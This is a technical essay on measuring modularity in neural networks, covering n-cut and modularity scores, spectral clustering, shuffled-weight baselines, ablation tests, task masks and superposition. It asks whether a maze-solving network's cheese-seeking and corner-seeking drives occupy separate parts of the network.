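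Take a chain of four neurons, one per layer, with connection weights of 1, 0.1 and 1. Their degrees are 1, 1.1, 1.1 and 1, and in both of these divisions each group has a volume of 2.1:

| Division | Crossing weight | n-cut | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 against 3 and 4 | 0.1 | 0.1/2.1 + 0.1/2.1 ≈ 0.095 | 2/2.1 − 0.5 ≈ 0.45 |
| 1 and 3 against 2 and 4 | 2.1 | 2.1/2.1 + 2.1/2.1 = 2 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

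The natural division cuts only the weak edge. The other division groups alternate layers together, so every edge runs between groups. *Community Structure in Graphs* (2007) notes that a large negative Q can indicate groups with few edges inside them and many between them, which is how layers are connected.

When all the groups have equal volume, Q equals 1 − 1/*k* − n-cut/*k*, so both scores rank divisions in the same order. They can disagree when the volumes differ.

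### Finding the groups

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is an NP-hard problem, meaning that it belongs to a class with no known efficient general solution. Filan and colleagues used an approximate method called spectral clustering:

1. Write the edge weights as a matrix A, with one row and one column per node, and put the nodes' degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D.
2. Calculate the normalised Laplacian, L = D⁻¹(D − A). If every node holds a number, L replaces it with the difference between that number and the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers.
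3. Find the *k* eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that L merely rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. When the eigenvalue is small, strongly connected nodes have similar numbers.
4. Use each node's entries in the *k* eigenvectors as its coordinates.
5. Group nearby nodes with *k*-means, which assigns each point to the nearest group centre, recalculates the centres, and repeats.

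For the four-neuron chain, the first eigenvector, (1, 1, 1, 1), has an eigenvalue of 0 and doesn't distinguish the neurons. The second is about (1, 0.91, −0.91, −1), with an eigenvalue of about 0.09. Neurons 1 and 2 are therefore close together and far from neurons 3 and 4, so *k*-means recovers the natural division.

Von Luxburg says the method is popular mainly because the calculation is simple, and warns that the result can be much worse than the best division. A high n-cut may therefore mean that the algorithm missed a good division.

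### Absolute and relative clusterability

Newman and Girvan point out that their algorithms always return some division, even for a random network. That division can also have a high Q. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, considered random graphs of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of sharing an edge. Such a graph has about 400 edges. A random division into seven equal groups would leave about eight edges inside each group, but there are so many possible divisions that one can typically find one with about 36. That gives a Q of about 0.49, well above the usual threshold, in a graph with no built-in groups. The highest Q also tends to rise with the size of the network, so *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) recommends comparing a network's highest Q with that of a random graph of the same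 size.

Filan and colleagues therefore measure clusterability in two ways. *Absolute clusterability* is a low n-cut. *Relative clusterability* is an n-cut lower than that of the same network after its weights are shuffled within each layer. Shuffling keeps the number of connections in each layer and the sizes of their weights, and changes only their arrangement. They made 50 shuffled copies of each network they trained. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50, the probability of this happening by chance is below 0.02.

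The two measures can give opposite results. In one experiment, Filan and colleagues trained digit classifiers with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero. The trained networks had an average n-cut of 9.06, which made them more clusterable than untrained networks (10.2 to 10.4) but less clusterable than their own shuffled copies (6.50). A few large weights among many tiny ones are easy to divide into groups, even when their positions are shuffled.

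### Which trained networks are clusterable

The main experiments used fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, which learned to classify either handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Filan and colleagues trained five networks in each condition and divided each into 12 groups. They also tested the effects of dropout and of pruning, which here meant gradually setting 90% of the weights to zero while training continued. For digits, the results were:

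| Training | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut of both trained and shuffled networks, so most of its effect was on absolute clusterability. Dropout widened the gap between trained and shuffled networks. Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the non-zero weights of pruned networks, which kept the pattern of surviving connections. The trained networks were still more clusterable than the shuffled ones, so the pattern alone does not explain the result.

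These networks are reliably more clusterable than chance, but their groups are far from separate. Assigning neurons at random to 12 equal groups would give an n-cut of about 11, because eleven-twelfths of the edge weight would cross between groups. The lowest n-cut in the table is 8.35, which means that about 70% of the average group's edge weight still connects to neurons outside the group.

The results for convolutional networks were weaker. With standard training, none of the five small networks trained on digits had a lower n-cut than every one of its shuffled copies. After pruning, the trained networks were on average less clusterable than the copies, with a mean n-cut of 10.46 against 10.03. VGG, a larger network trained on small colour photographs, was reliably more clusterable than its shuffled copies only when training combined dropout with pruning.

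Filan and colleagues also tested six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and compared each with 100 shuffled copies. All six were more clusterable than at least 99 of their copies, but some of the differences were tiny. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, while its copies averaged 4.185. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut, 2.906, but its copies averaged 2.938, so the low value comes mostly from its architecture, which splits many layers into parallel branches, rather than from training.

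The maze network is convolutional too, so its two drives could be functionally separate without producing clear clusters in its weights.

### Do independent subtasks produce clusters?

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network calculate different things independently. To test this, they built the "halves" datasets, in which each image contains two narrowed pictures side by side.

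In the "same" version, both pictures belong to one class, such as two 7s, and the right answer is that class. In the "diff" version, the network receives pictures from two independently chosen classes and must give the last digit of their sum, so the answer for a 7 and an 8 is 5. The network must recognise both pictures, but the neurons processing one can work independently of those processing the other until the final addition. If independent subtasks produce clusters, networks trained on "diff" should be more clusterable than those trained on "same". The clothing version uses the same rules, with an arbitrary number for each type of clothing.

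The pruned networks gave these results, where the gap is the shuffled average minus the trained n-cut:

| Pictures and task | n-cut | Shuffled average | Gap | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, same | 8.92 | 9.04 | 0.11 | 3 of 5 |
| Digits, diff | 8.46 | 9.18 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Clothing, same | 8.45 | 8.80 | 0.35 | 4 of 5 |
| Clothing, diff | 8.64 | 9.05 | 0.41 | 5 of 5 |

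The prediction held for relative clusterability, since the gap was larger for the "diff" networks on both digits and clothing. In absolute terms it held only for digits, because on clothing the "diff" networks had higher n-cuts than the "same" networks. The unpruned networks showed the same pattern.

The relative result is better evidence than the absolute score, because the two tasks may lead to different distributions of weights, which affect the absolute score. The clothing test is less informative than the digit test, because the "diff" networks got only about 72% of new images right and may not have learned the two subtasks well.

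Even so, it would be hard to infer independent subtasks from a gap. Networks trained with dropout to classify single digits had a gap of 0.90, larger than the gap that the two independent subtasks produced without dropout. Filan and colleagues also trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. Networks that could not learn the labels did not become relatively clusterable. When the dataset was small enough to memorise, networks trained without dropout had a gap of 0.41, the same as for the clothing "diff" task. Random labels contain no subtasks, so learning of any kind seems to produce some clustering.

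Results on other datasets were similarly uneven. For convolutional networks, the researchers put the two images in separate input channels instead of side by side. The "diff" networks were somewhat more clusterable than the "same" networks, but after pruning, no network of either kind had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies. Another experiment mixed images of digits with images of vertical lines that the network had to count. If separate regions handled separate types of input, networks trained on the mixture should have had lower n-cuts than those trained on either type alone, but their n-cuts fell in between. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) describes the dataset experiments as yielding "ambiguous results that are not predicted by any simple theory".

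Cheese-seeking and corner-seeking are less independent than the two halves of a "diff" image, since both depend on where the walls are. If two fully independent subtasks have only a modest effect on how clusterable the weights are, two drives that share some processing may have no effect.

### What the weight graph leaves out

The graph leaves out biases, the constants that a network adds to each neuron's input. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero when their total input is negative. A large negative bias can keep such a neuron at zero on every input, yet all its connections still count as edges. For the same reason, the graph doesn't show which connections carry signals on the inputs that matter, such as mazes where the two drives conflict.

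The n-cut can also change when the network's behaviour does not. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. Doing this to neuron 3 in the four-neuron chain changes the weights from 1, 0.1 and 1 to 1, 1 and 0.1. The natural division's n-cut rises from 0.095 to 1.17, and even the best division, which isolates neuron 4, scores 1.02, so the network now appears poorly divided. Filan and colleagues recognised this problem and fixed the scale of the weights when they trained networks to be clusterable.

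Using absolute weights is a particular problem for competing drives. If the cheese drive suppresses the corner drive through strong negative weights, the graph will show them as closely connected, and a clustering algorithm may merge them. Newman cautions that a heavy edge does not always mean two nodes belong together, and gives the example of air traffic between Los Angeles and Tokyo, which are neither close nor similar.

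#### The number of groups

The experimenter also has to choose the number of groups. Filan and colleagues got similar results with 4, 7, 10 and 12 groups. With two groups, which might seem natural for two drives, none of the 40 digit and clothing networks they tested was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies. Trained and shuffled networks both had n-cuts of about 0.3.

This is probably because the best two-way cut of a layered network separates its early layers from its late ones. If all the weights in these networks had the same average size, a cut between the first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of about 0.34, close to the observed values. Shuffling weights within layers would not change this. Dividing the graph in two may therefore separate two stages of processing that each serve both drives.

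### Measuring exchanged information instead

These objections have led some alignment researchers to propose measuring how much information groups of neurons exchange while the network runs. The natural starting point is *mutual information*, the number of bits that one variable's value reveals about another's, although two groups can have mutual information without exchanging any information. In the training mazes, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner, so neurons that track the cheese and neurons that track the corner would have related activations even with no connection between them.

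The proposal gets around this by intervening. The experimenter applies what is essentially resample ablation to one group of neurons, B, and records how another group, C, responds. The information that B sends to C is

Σ P(*b*) × P(*c* | do(*b*)) × log₂[P(*c* | do(*b*)) / P(*c*)]

summed over all values of *b* and *c*. P(*b*) is how often B normally takes the value *b*, P(*c* | do(*b*)) is how often C takes the value *c* when the experimenter sets B to *b*, and P(*c*) is how often *c* occurs across all these interventions.

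Suppose the cheese is on the left in half the mazes and on the right in the other half, and B and C each detect its side directly from the input. The mutual information between B and C is 1 bit. But setting B to "left" or "right" does not affect C, so the formula gives 0. If C instead copies B, the formula gives 1 bit.

To measure modularity, one would calculate the exchange across many two-way divisions of the network and divide the average by the minimum. A high ratio would mean that at least one division has unusually little exchange across it. There are far too many possible divisions to test them all, so in practice one would have to sample them, perhaps using the weight graph to choose candidates.

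When the researchers proposed this measure, they had no proof that it was the right one and had tried it only on a thought experiment about coin tosses. They had not settled which values to give B, how to keep the measure from favoring very small groups because they send little information, or how to handle groups that span several layers and send information both ways. The formula can also miss a dependence. If C signals whether B agrees with the input, then setting B to "left" makes C signal "agree" in half the mazes, and so does setting it to "right". The formula gives 0 bits, although C depends on B in every maze. Calculating the exchange separately for each input would reveal the dependence.

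Researchers have taken related measures further in practice. *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020) measured how much information passes from one layer to the next when random noise replaces the earlier layer's activations. That measure applies to whole layers, not to groups that might carry separate drives. In *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, Hintze and Adami (2023) measured how much information a group of neurons relays from the inputs to the outputs, and used a search algorithm to find the groups that carry a particular function. This comes closer to locating a drive's components, although a group that relays information for one function may still exchange a lot of information with other groups.

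It also matters whether one groups neurons by what they respond to or by what they affect. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) compared the two within hidden layers and found that they consistently produced different groups. In the maze, neurons that respond to the same feature, such as a wall near the cheese, might push towards different moves.

Researchers still use the weight graph to study networks much like the one in the maze. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) used a clustering method called Louvain, which looks for divisions with a high Q, on networks trained by reinforcement learning to navigate. The paper found groups that specialised in movement along a particular axis, and confirmed their roles by altering each group's weights.

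## Whether groups found in the graph do different jobs

Groups can have strong internal connections and weak connections to each other but still do the same job. Suppose an engineer places two copies of the maze network side by side, with no connections between them, and averages their logits. A clustering algorithm could separate the two copies almost perfectly, yet each would contain both the cheese drive and the corner drive. To learn what a group does, an experimenter has to run the network and see what the group responds to or how the network behaves without it.

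### Importance and coherence

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* starts from an ideal network in which every subtask is necessary and has its own group of neurons, which performs only that subtask. In such a network, removing a group should harm performance, and the neurons within a group should respond to related features. The paper calls these properties *importance* and *coherence*.

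The researchers used spectral clustering to divide small image classifiers into 16 groups and large ones into 32. They built some graphs from the weights and others from correlations between activations. Neurons at different depths tend to represent different things, so the researchers split each group by layer and tested each piece separately. They therefore did not test whether a group that spans several layers does a single job.

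They measured a piece's importance by cutting all the weights into and out of it and recording the fall in accuracy on new images. They also calculated the *class range*, which is the largest fall for any class of image minus the smallest. If removing a piece lowers accuracy by 30 points on cats and not at all on ships, its class range is at least 30. As a second measure of coherence, they generated an image that activated the piece's neurons as strongly as possible. If a single image can strongly activate all the neurons, the neurons probably detect related features.

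They compared each piece with 19 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer. This ranks the piece among 20 sets, and the rank converts to a percentile *p*, from 0.025 for a piece that beats all 19 random sets to 0.975 for one that loses to all of them. For a network with *n* pieces,

Fisher statistic = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*

The statistic would average 0.98 if the pieces were no different from random sets. A higher value means unusually many pieces rank near the top. The table gives the results for groups based on the weights of the whole network, with values significantly above 0.98 in bold. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

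| Network and images | Importance | Class range | Response to generated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | **2.13** | 0.91 | **1.32** |
| Small convolutional, digits | **1.29** | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | **1.50** | **2.12** | **1.46** |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | **2.54** | 0.49 | **1.72** |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | not tested | not tested | **1.91** |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | **1.42** | 1.13 | not tested |

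Every network tested by ablation passed the importance test. All but the small convolutional network passed the coherence test based on generated images. The weights alone therefore contain some information about function.

The class range is the closest of these measures to a double dissociation, since it detects damage that affects some behaviours and spares others. Only the CIFAR-10 network passed on this measure. In VGG-16, removing a group damaged the classes more evenly than removing a random set did, though it did more damage overall. A group could still have a distinct job that serves many classes, such as detecting wheels. But an engineer could not expect to remove one class by removing one group, and removing one drive may be just as hard.

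The researchers also tested a task with known subtasks, the one from the previous section in which the network is given an image of two digits side by side and must output the last digit of their sum. Almost every group in the first layer responded mainly to one side of the image. This is encouraging, but specialization is easiest to find in the first layer because its input is the pixels themselves.

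#### Often important, but not on average

The researchers also measured how much damage a typical piece did compared with its random sets. If ablating a piece lowers accuracy by *x*, and ablating its random sets lowers it by an average of μ, the piece scores 2*x*/(*x* + μ). The score is 1 when the two drops are equal, and the *effect measure* is the average score over all pieces. It was 1.12 for the fully connected network and 1.21 for VGG-16. It was below 1 for the other three networks, although all three had passed the importance test: 0.84 for the small convolutional network, 0.68 for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.93 for ResNet-18.

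Both results are possible because the Fisher statistic depends mostly on the pieces near the top. A piece that ranks first adds 3.69 to the sum, while one that ranks last adds 0.03. If half the pieces ranked first and half ranked last, the statistic would be 1.86. The researchers conclude that clustering can find some unusually important groups even when the typical group matters no more than a random one.

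The effect measure also limits how much a large effect can raise the score. Suppose one piece does three times as much damage as its random sets and another does none. On average, the two pieces do 1.5 times as much damage as random sets, but their scores are 1.5 and 0, which average 0.75. An effect measure below 1 therefore does not mean that the pieces did less damage in total than random sets.

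Groups of near-identical neurons could also pass the coherence test without performing a subtask. The researchers reply that grouping neurons by activations should capture more of these copies than grouping them by weights, yet the activation-based groups were not reliably more important or coherent. In the CIFAR-10 network, however, the activation-based groups were much more coherent, with a statistic of 2.34 compared with 1.46 for the weight-based groups. The researchers trained that network with dropout, which encourages copies, so redundancy may explain part of its result.

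### Grouping neurons by what they respond to or what they affect

Another option is to group neurons by function from the start, without using the weights. This requires deciding what makes two neurons functionally similar. *Clustering units in neural networks* compares *upstream* similarity, which depends on what the neurons respond to, with *downstream* similarity, which depends on what they affect.

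One upstream measure is how closely two neurons' activations vary together across inputs, and the other is whether the same small changes to an input affect both. On the downstream side, the first measure is whether changing either neuron shifts the network's outputs in the same way. The second is the size of

∂²L / ∂*h*ᵢ ∂*h*ⱼ

averaged over the inputs, where L is the loss and *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the two activations. It measures how much a small change in one neuron alters the effect of changing the other, so it looks like a small-scale version of the interaction from a joint ablation.

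The second derivative is a poor substitute for a joint ablation, though. The networks used ReLU neurons, so their logits respond linearly to small enough changes, and the second derivative comes entirely from the formula that turns logits into the loss. As with probabilities in the maze, such an interaction doesn't show whether two components back each other up.

The researchers trained over 300 fully connected networks to classify digits. For each hidden layer, they calculated the four measures, with and without a correction for differences in scale, and searched for the division with the highest Q. Measures of the same kind usually produced similar groups, but upstream and downstream measures produced very different ones. This also held in wider and deeper networks. Training made the upstream and downstream groups only slightly more alike. An earlier version of *Clustering units in neural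 networks* reports moderate agreement between the two kinds of group when a strong penalty pushed many weights towards zero, but only for the downstream measures without the scale correction.

Agreement between measures does not always indicate learned structure. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, while the upstream measures came to agree only through training.

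#### Copies that look like modules

Dropout raised Q more than either of the two weight penalties the researchers tried, especially for upstream measures. They had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of groups hardly changed, but the neurons within each group became near-copies of one another. This redundancy may also explain why dropout made the weight graphs in the previous section more clusterable.

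A high score can therefore come from groups of near-copies as well as from groups that do different jobs. Near-copies can also compensate for each other when only some are ablated, so it makes sense to ablate such a group as a whole.

#### Which grouping suits a drive

A drive is an influence on behaviour, so downstream groups seem the more natural candidates. But a downstream measure may merge the two drives when the cheese is near the top-right corner, because both then push the network the same way. The experimenter should therefore use mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. Even then, cheese detectors in early layers may be hard to assign, because later layers can use the same detector to favour different moves in different mazes.

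### Learning a mask for each task

The methods so far look for groups first and then ask what they do. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, worked in the other direction, starting from a task and searching for the weights it needs. They looked at weights because two tasks can share a neuron that merely passes on signals, while the weights that do the computing for each task differ. Their method has four steps:

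1. Train a network on the full task and freeze its weights.
2. Choose a subtask and give each weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9.
3. Repeatedly draw a random set of weights to keep, set the others to zero, and adjust the probabilities to reduce errors on the subtask. A penalty lowers the probability of keeping any weight that the subtask doesn't need.
4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above one half.

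The list of kept and removed weights is called a *mask*. A mask cannot strengthen or weaken the weights it keeps, which limits how much it can change what the network does.

Csordás and colleagues measured the overlap between two masks in two ways. *Intersection over union* is the number of shared weights divided by the number that either task uses. *Intersection over minimum* is the number of shared weights divided by the size of the smaller set. If one task uses 100 weights and another uses the same 100 plus 300 more, the first measure is 0.25 and the second is 1.

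#### Different operations, same inputs and outputs

In one experiment, a network had to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input specified which to perform. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the first and last layers than in the middle ones.

The mask for multiplication kept 3.8 times as many weights as the mask for addition, so their intersection over union could not exceed about 0.26, even if multiplication used every weight that addition did. Csordás and colleagues generally avoided drawing conclusions from overlap alone, because it is unclear how much sharing to expect between two tasks. They relied mainly on what the network could still do under each mask. When they applied one operation's mask and asked for the other operation, a feedforward network tended to perform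 the mask's operation instead. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, tended to give invalid answers. Csordás and colleagues took this as a sign that the recurrent network had learned the two operations in a more intertwined way.

#### The same operation, learned twice

In another experiment, the network had to add two pairs of numbers, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. A single set of weights could in principle handle both sums, because the feedforward network received only one pair at a time. The accuracies below are for that network:

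| Weights kept | *a* + *b* correct (%) | *c* + *d* correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 |
| Only those in the mask for *a* + *b* | 100 | 1 |
| All except those in the mask for *a* + *b* | 20 | 94 |
| Only those in the mask for *c* + *d* | 1 | 100 |
| All except those in the mask for *c* + *d* | 92 | 21 |

Removing either mask's weights greatly lowers accuracy on one sum and has little effect on the other. This is a strong double dissociation, but the network learned the same operation, addition, in both sets of weights. The split was even clearer in a recurrent network, with 2% accuracy on one sum and 99% or 100% on the other.

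A double dissociation can therefore show that two behaviours depend on separate parts without showing that the parts do different kinds of work. This distinction may not matter to an engineer who only wants to remove one behaviour, but it matters when counting drives. Separate detectors for cheese on the left and on the right, like those imagined earlier, could dissociate perfectly and still serve one drive.

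Without the weights for *a* + *b*, the feedforward network still got 20% of the sums right, compared with about 1% for guessing. Some of the remaining weights could evidently compute some of the sums. A mask shows one set of weights that is sufficient for a task, and there may be others.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on whether tasks use the same inputs and outputs than on whether the tasks are similar. Cheese-seeking and corner-seeking both take a picture of the maze as input and choose from the same few moves as output, so the two drives probably share weights in the first and last layers, even if they use separate weights in the middle layers.

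Csordás and colleagues also found little reuse of weights when they trained a network on a series of digit tasks, each with the pixels rearranged in a different way. The network could relearn its first layer for each task, so it could have undone the rearrangement there and reused all the later layers. But it shared less than 20% of its weights with earlier tasks until it began to run out of unused ones.

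#### Weights for particular cases

A mask can also miss weights that the network needs for the same skill in other situations. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They then trained a mask on a subset of the examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other commands appeared in combinations. In a recurrent network, the mask removed almost half the output weights for the jump action, and the network did much worse on combinations that included jumping. The network had used extra weights for these combinations, although they followed the same rules as combinations of other commands.

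Similarly, a mask trained on mazes with nearby cheese might leave out weights that the network uses to seek distant cheese. A mask's training mazes therefore have to cover the full range of situations in which the drive operates.

Masks can also reveal specialised parts of a network that clustering might miss. Csordás and colleagues trained masks for CIFAR-10 classifiers on nine of the ten classes, leaving the output layer's weights for the missing class in place. Accuracy fell sharply on that class but only slightly on the others. A network without the weights specific to aeroplanes tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

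#### Does the mask find a mechanism or create one?

Other researchers have shown that a mask can make even a network with random weights perform fairly well on a simple task, so a mask might build a new mechanism out of a trained network's weights instead of revealing the one the network uses. To check this, Csordás and colleagues applied masks to about half of a network's layers and left the rest intact. If the masked layers had switched to a different method, the intact layers should have been unable to use their output. Accuracy fell only a little in every case except one, a large feedforward network on the double-addition task with the mask on its early layers.

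They also trained two masks for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes, and repeated this for ten pairs in each of ten networks. The two masks' intersection over union averaged 93%, so the masks depended little on chance. Agreement would be lower in a network with spare copies, since each mask could include a different copy.

### Training a network to be clusterable

If clusters and functions usually go together, forcing a network to form separate clusters should also make them specialise. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested this. They divided the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into *k* groups, paired the groups across the two sides, and measured

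C = (sum of squared weights within paired groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

C is 1 when no weight crosses between groups, and about 1/*k* when the groups are equal in size and unrelated to the weights. Squaring gives large weights more influence than they have in the normalised cut.

In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the best division into two groups had a C of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. This small difference may be overstated, because the clustering method does not force the groups to be equal in size. If the groups held 72% and 28% of the neurons on each side, randomly arranged weights would give a C of 0.72² + 0.28², or about 0.6. Pythia-70m, a small language model, scored 0.60 with two groups and 0.24 with four, slightly below the chance value of 0.25.

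#### The training penalty

Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to reduce their errors and raise C at the same time:

training loss = ordinary loss − λC

The constant λ sets how much weight C gets. In most experiments, neighbouring neurons were assigned to four equal groups at the start, because groups from a clustering algorithm gave no lasting advantage. The method was very effective at changing the wiring. After two passes through the training data, C in Pythia-70m had risen to 0.98 with two groups and 0.97 with four.

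#### One group on or off

Golechha and colleagues ran two kinds of ablation to find out whether the groups did different jobs. They set all groups but one to zero to test whether the remaining group was *sufficient* for a class, and turned off only one group to test whether it was *necessary*.

In the CIFAR-10 network trained to be clusterable, one group was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. Another was nearly sufficient for ships and also helped with aeroplanes and birds. Groups in an ordinary network, trained without the clusterability penalty, also specialised in particular classes, which weakens these results as evidence for specialised modules.

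The results for language models were no better. In Gemma, a language model further trained on chemistry questions, groups showed hardly any specialisation by topic with or without the penalty, and the clusterable version performed worse. Individual groups in GPT-2 and Pythia usually could not produce the right answer alone. It is unclear whether the penalty made GPT-2's groups more specialised, because the paper's main text and appendix interpret the same kind of count in opposite ways.

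The training also led to smaller circuits. For each CIFAR-10 class, Golechha and colleagues removed connections that the network did not need for that class and counted the parameters left in the resulting circuit. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61.25% more parameters on average than those in the clusterable one. By the paper's count, the penalised connections made up only 0.37% of the network's parameters, so their removal alone could not explain the difference. Results on digits were similar.

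An earlier abstract, which the research training programme MATS lists on its website, describes the clusters as learning "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits". The later version keeps the claim about size but reports no additional specialisation. The comparison with ordinary networks accounts for this change, and any claim that a cluster has a special job needs a similar comparison.

Separate wiring might not produce separate functions. The measure applies to one weight matrix at a time, so the layers on either side can mix the groups' signals unless the groups line up from one layer to the next. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries information around every MLP block. Finally, the penalty doesn't depend on whether the groups do different jobs, so four groups that each do a quarter of every job would satisfy it just as well as four specialized ones.

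### Using a graph score to test two drives

Graph methods are most useful for choosing what to ablate. An experimenter could easily ablate a few dozen candidate groups identified from the weights and compare each group's effects on cheese-seeking and corner-seeking, using random groups and new mazes as controls.

Wiring can also help explain an interaction. If no path leads from A to B or from B to A, ablating one cannot change the other's activations. Any interaction between them must then arise in later components that receive signals from both, or in the formula that computes the score. This argument requires the paths to be absent and not just weak, since a weak connection may still carry a decisive signal.

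But a high graph score cannot show that two drives are separate. The two copies of the maze network would score almost perfectly, even though each copy contains both drives. A low score cannot show that the drives are inseparable either, because parts with different functions can be densely connected to each other.

The methods that divide neurons into groups also place each neuron in exactly one group. If a neuron serves both cheese-seeking and corner-seeking, the algorithm will still assign it to one group, which hides the fact that the two drives share it.

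## How shared units and superposition spoil a clean separation

A neuron can serve both cheese-seeking and corner-seeking for two reasons, which researchers often confuse. The two drives' signals may be entirely separate but spread over the same neurons, or the signals themselves may overlap. In both cases an experimenter will find **polysemantic units**, which are neurons or other units that respond to several unrelated features (properties of the input that the network represents). Ablating such a unit damages both drives. If the signals are separate, the experimenter can avoid this by ablating something other than neurons. If they overlap, there may be no way to ablate one drive without damaging the other.

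### Separate signals on the same neurons

We can draw the activations of two neurons as a point in a plane. Suppose drive 1 pushes the point along the direction *u* = (0.8, 0.6) and drive 2 pushes it along *v* = (0.6, −0.8). If the drives have strengths *a* and *b*, the activations are *au* + *bv*. A later layer can read drive 1's strength by taking the dot product with *u*, that is, by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of *u* and adding the results. The dot product of *u* and *v* is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the directions are at right angles and neither drive affects the readout of the other.

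Now set neuron 1 to zero. If only drive 1 is active, at strength 1, the activations change from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 0.6) and its readout falls from 1 to 0.36. If only drive 2 is active, they change from (0.6, −0.8) to (0, −0.8) and its readout falls from 1 to 0.64. An experimenter could instead remove a direction, by subtracting whatever part of the activations lies along it:

| Removed | Loss of drive 1's readout | Loss of drive 2's readout |
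|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 64% | 36% |
| Neuron 2 | 36% | 64% |
| Direction *u* | 100% | 0% |
| Direction *v* | 0% | 100% |

The drives dissociate perfectly, but ablating either neuron impairs both drives, which leaves only a weak crossed pattern. If *u* and *v* each lay at 45° to the neurons, all four neuron entries would be 50% and the crossed pattern would disappear.

The damage is worse when both drives are active, as they are at a decision square. With both at strength 1, setting neuron 1 to zero lowers drive 1's readout from 1 to −0.12 and drive 2's from 1 to 0.16, because what remains of each drive now leaks into the other's readout. Removing *u* instead still leaves drive 2's readout at exactly 1.

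In some layers of a network, nothing favours aligning features with individual neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that rotating every direction in a transformer's residual stream, then undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it, would leave the model identical. Passing neurons through a non-linear function does favour alignment, but not always strongly enough to produce it. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) therefore argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that a network's functions may be separable even if its neurons are unspecialised.

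### Signals that overlap

Let *u* now be (1, 0) and *v* be (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their dot product, 0.6, is the cosine of the angle between them. When only drive 2 is active, removing *u* changes the activations from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), and their dot product with *v* falls from 1 to 0.64. Drive 2 loses 36% of its readout even though the experimenter removed exactly the right direction for drive 1. The fractional loss is the square of the cosine, so a cosine of 0.1 would mean a loss of only 1%.

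A joint ablation gives a stranger result. Removing *u* lowers drive 2's readout by 0.36, removing *v* lowers it by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1. The interaction is

1 − 0.36 − 1 = −0.36

A negative interaction can indicate a chain, but here neither direction feeds the other. The geometry alone produces the interaction, because removing *v* leaves nothing for the removal of *u* to damage. An experimenter who finds a negative interaction between two directions should check whether the squared cosine already accounts for it, using inputs on which only one drive is active. With both drives at strength 1, drive 1 adds 0.6 to drive 2's intact readout, bringing it to 1.6, and the interaction becomes −0.96.

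These figures assume that later layers read drive 2 along *v* itself, but they could read it another way. With both drives active, the activations are (*a* + 0.6*b*, 0.8*b*). A later layer could use only neuron 2 and divide its activation by 0.8, which gives exactly *b* whatever the value of *a*. Removing *u* affects only neuron 1, so drive 2 would then lose nothing. How much damage the drives share therefore depends on how the rest of the network reads them, as well as on the cosine between their directions.

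### Three directions in a plane

In **superposition**, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles, so no linear readout can avoid the problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), illustrates this with three unit vectors in a plane, 120° apart. Each pair has a dot product of −½, and the three vectors add up to zero.

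No linear map can move the three features into independent spaces, where an experimenter could delete one without affecting the others, unless it erases all three. Linear maps preserve sums, so the three mapped directions would still add up to zero, and vectors in independent spaces can do that only if each of them is zero. Changing the angles doesn't help, because any three directions in a plane have a weighted sum that equals zero, with weights that aren't all zero.

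The same limit applies to reading the features. If *d* features are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², a linear readout from *m* dimensions has a total squared error of at least (*d* − *m*)σ². For three features in a plane, this minimum is σ², the same error as losing one feature completely.

Networks can do better because they aren't linear. If only feature 1 is present, its dot product is 1 and the other two are −½. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the readout is exact. Features 1 and 2 together give readouts of ½, ½ and 0, so each appears at half strength. If all three are equally strong, the activations cancel and no later computation can distinguish this input from one with no features.

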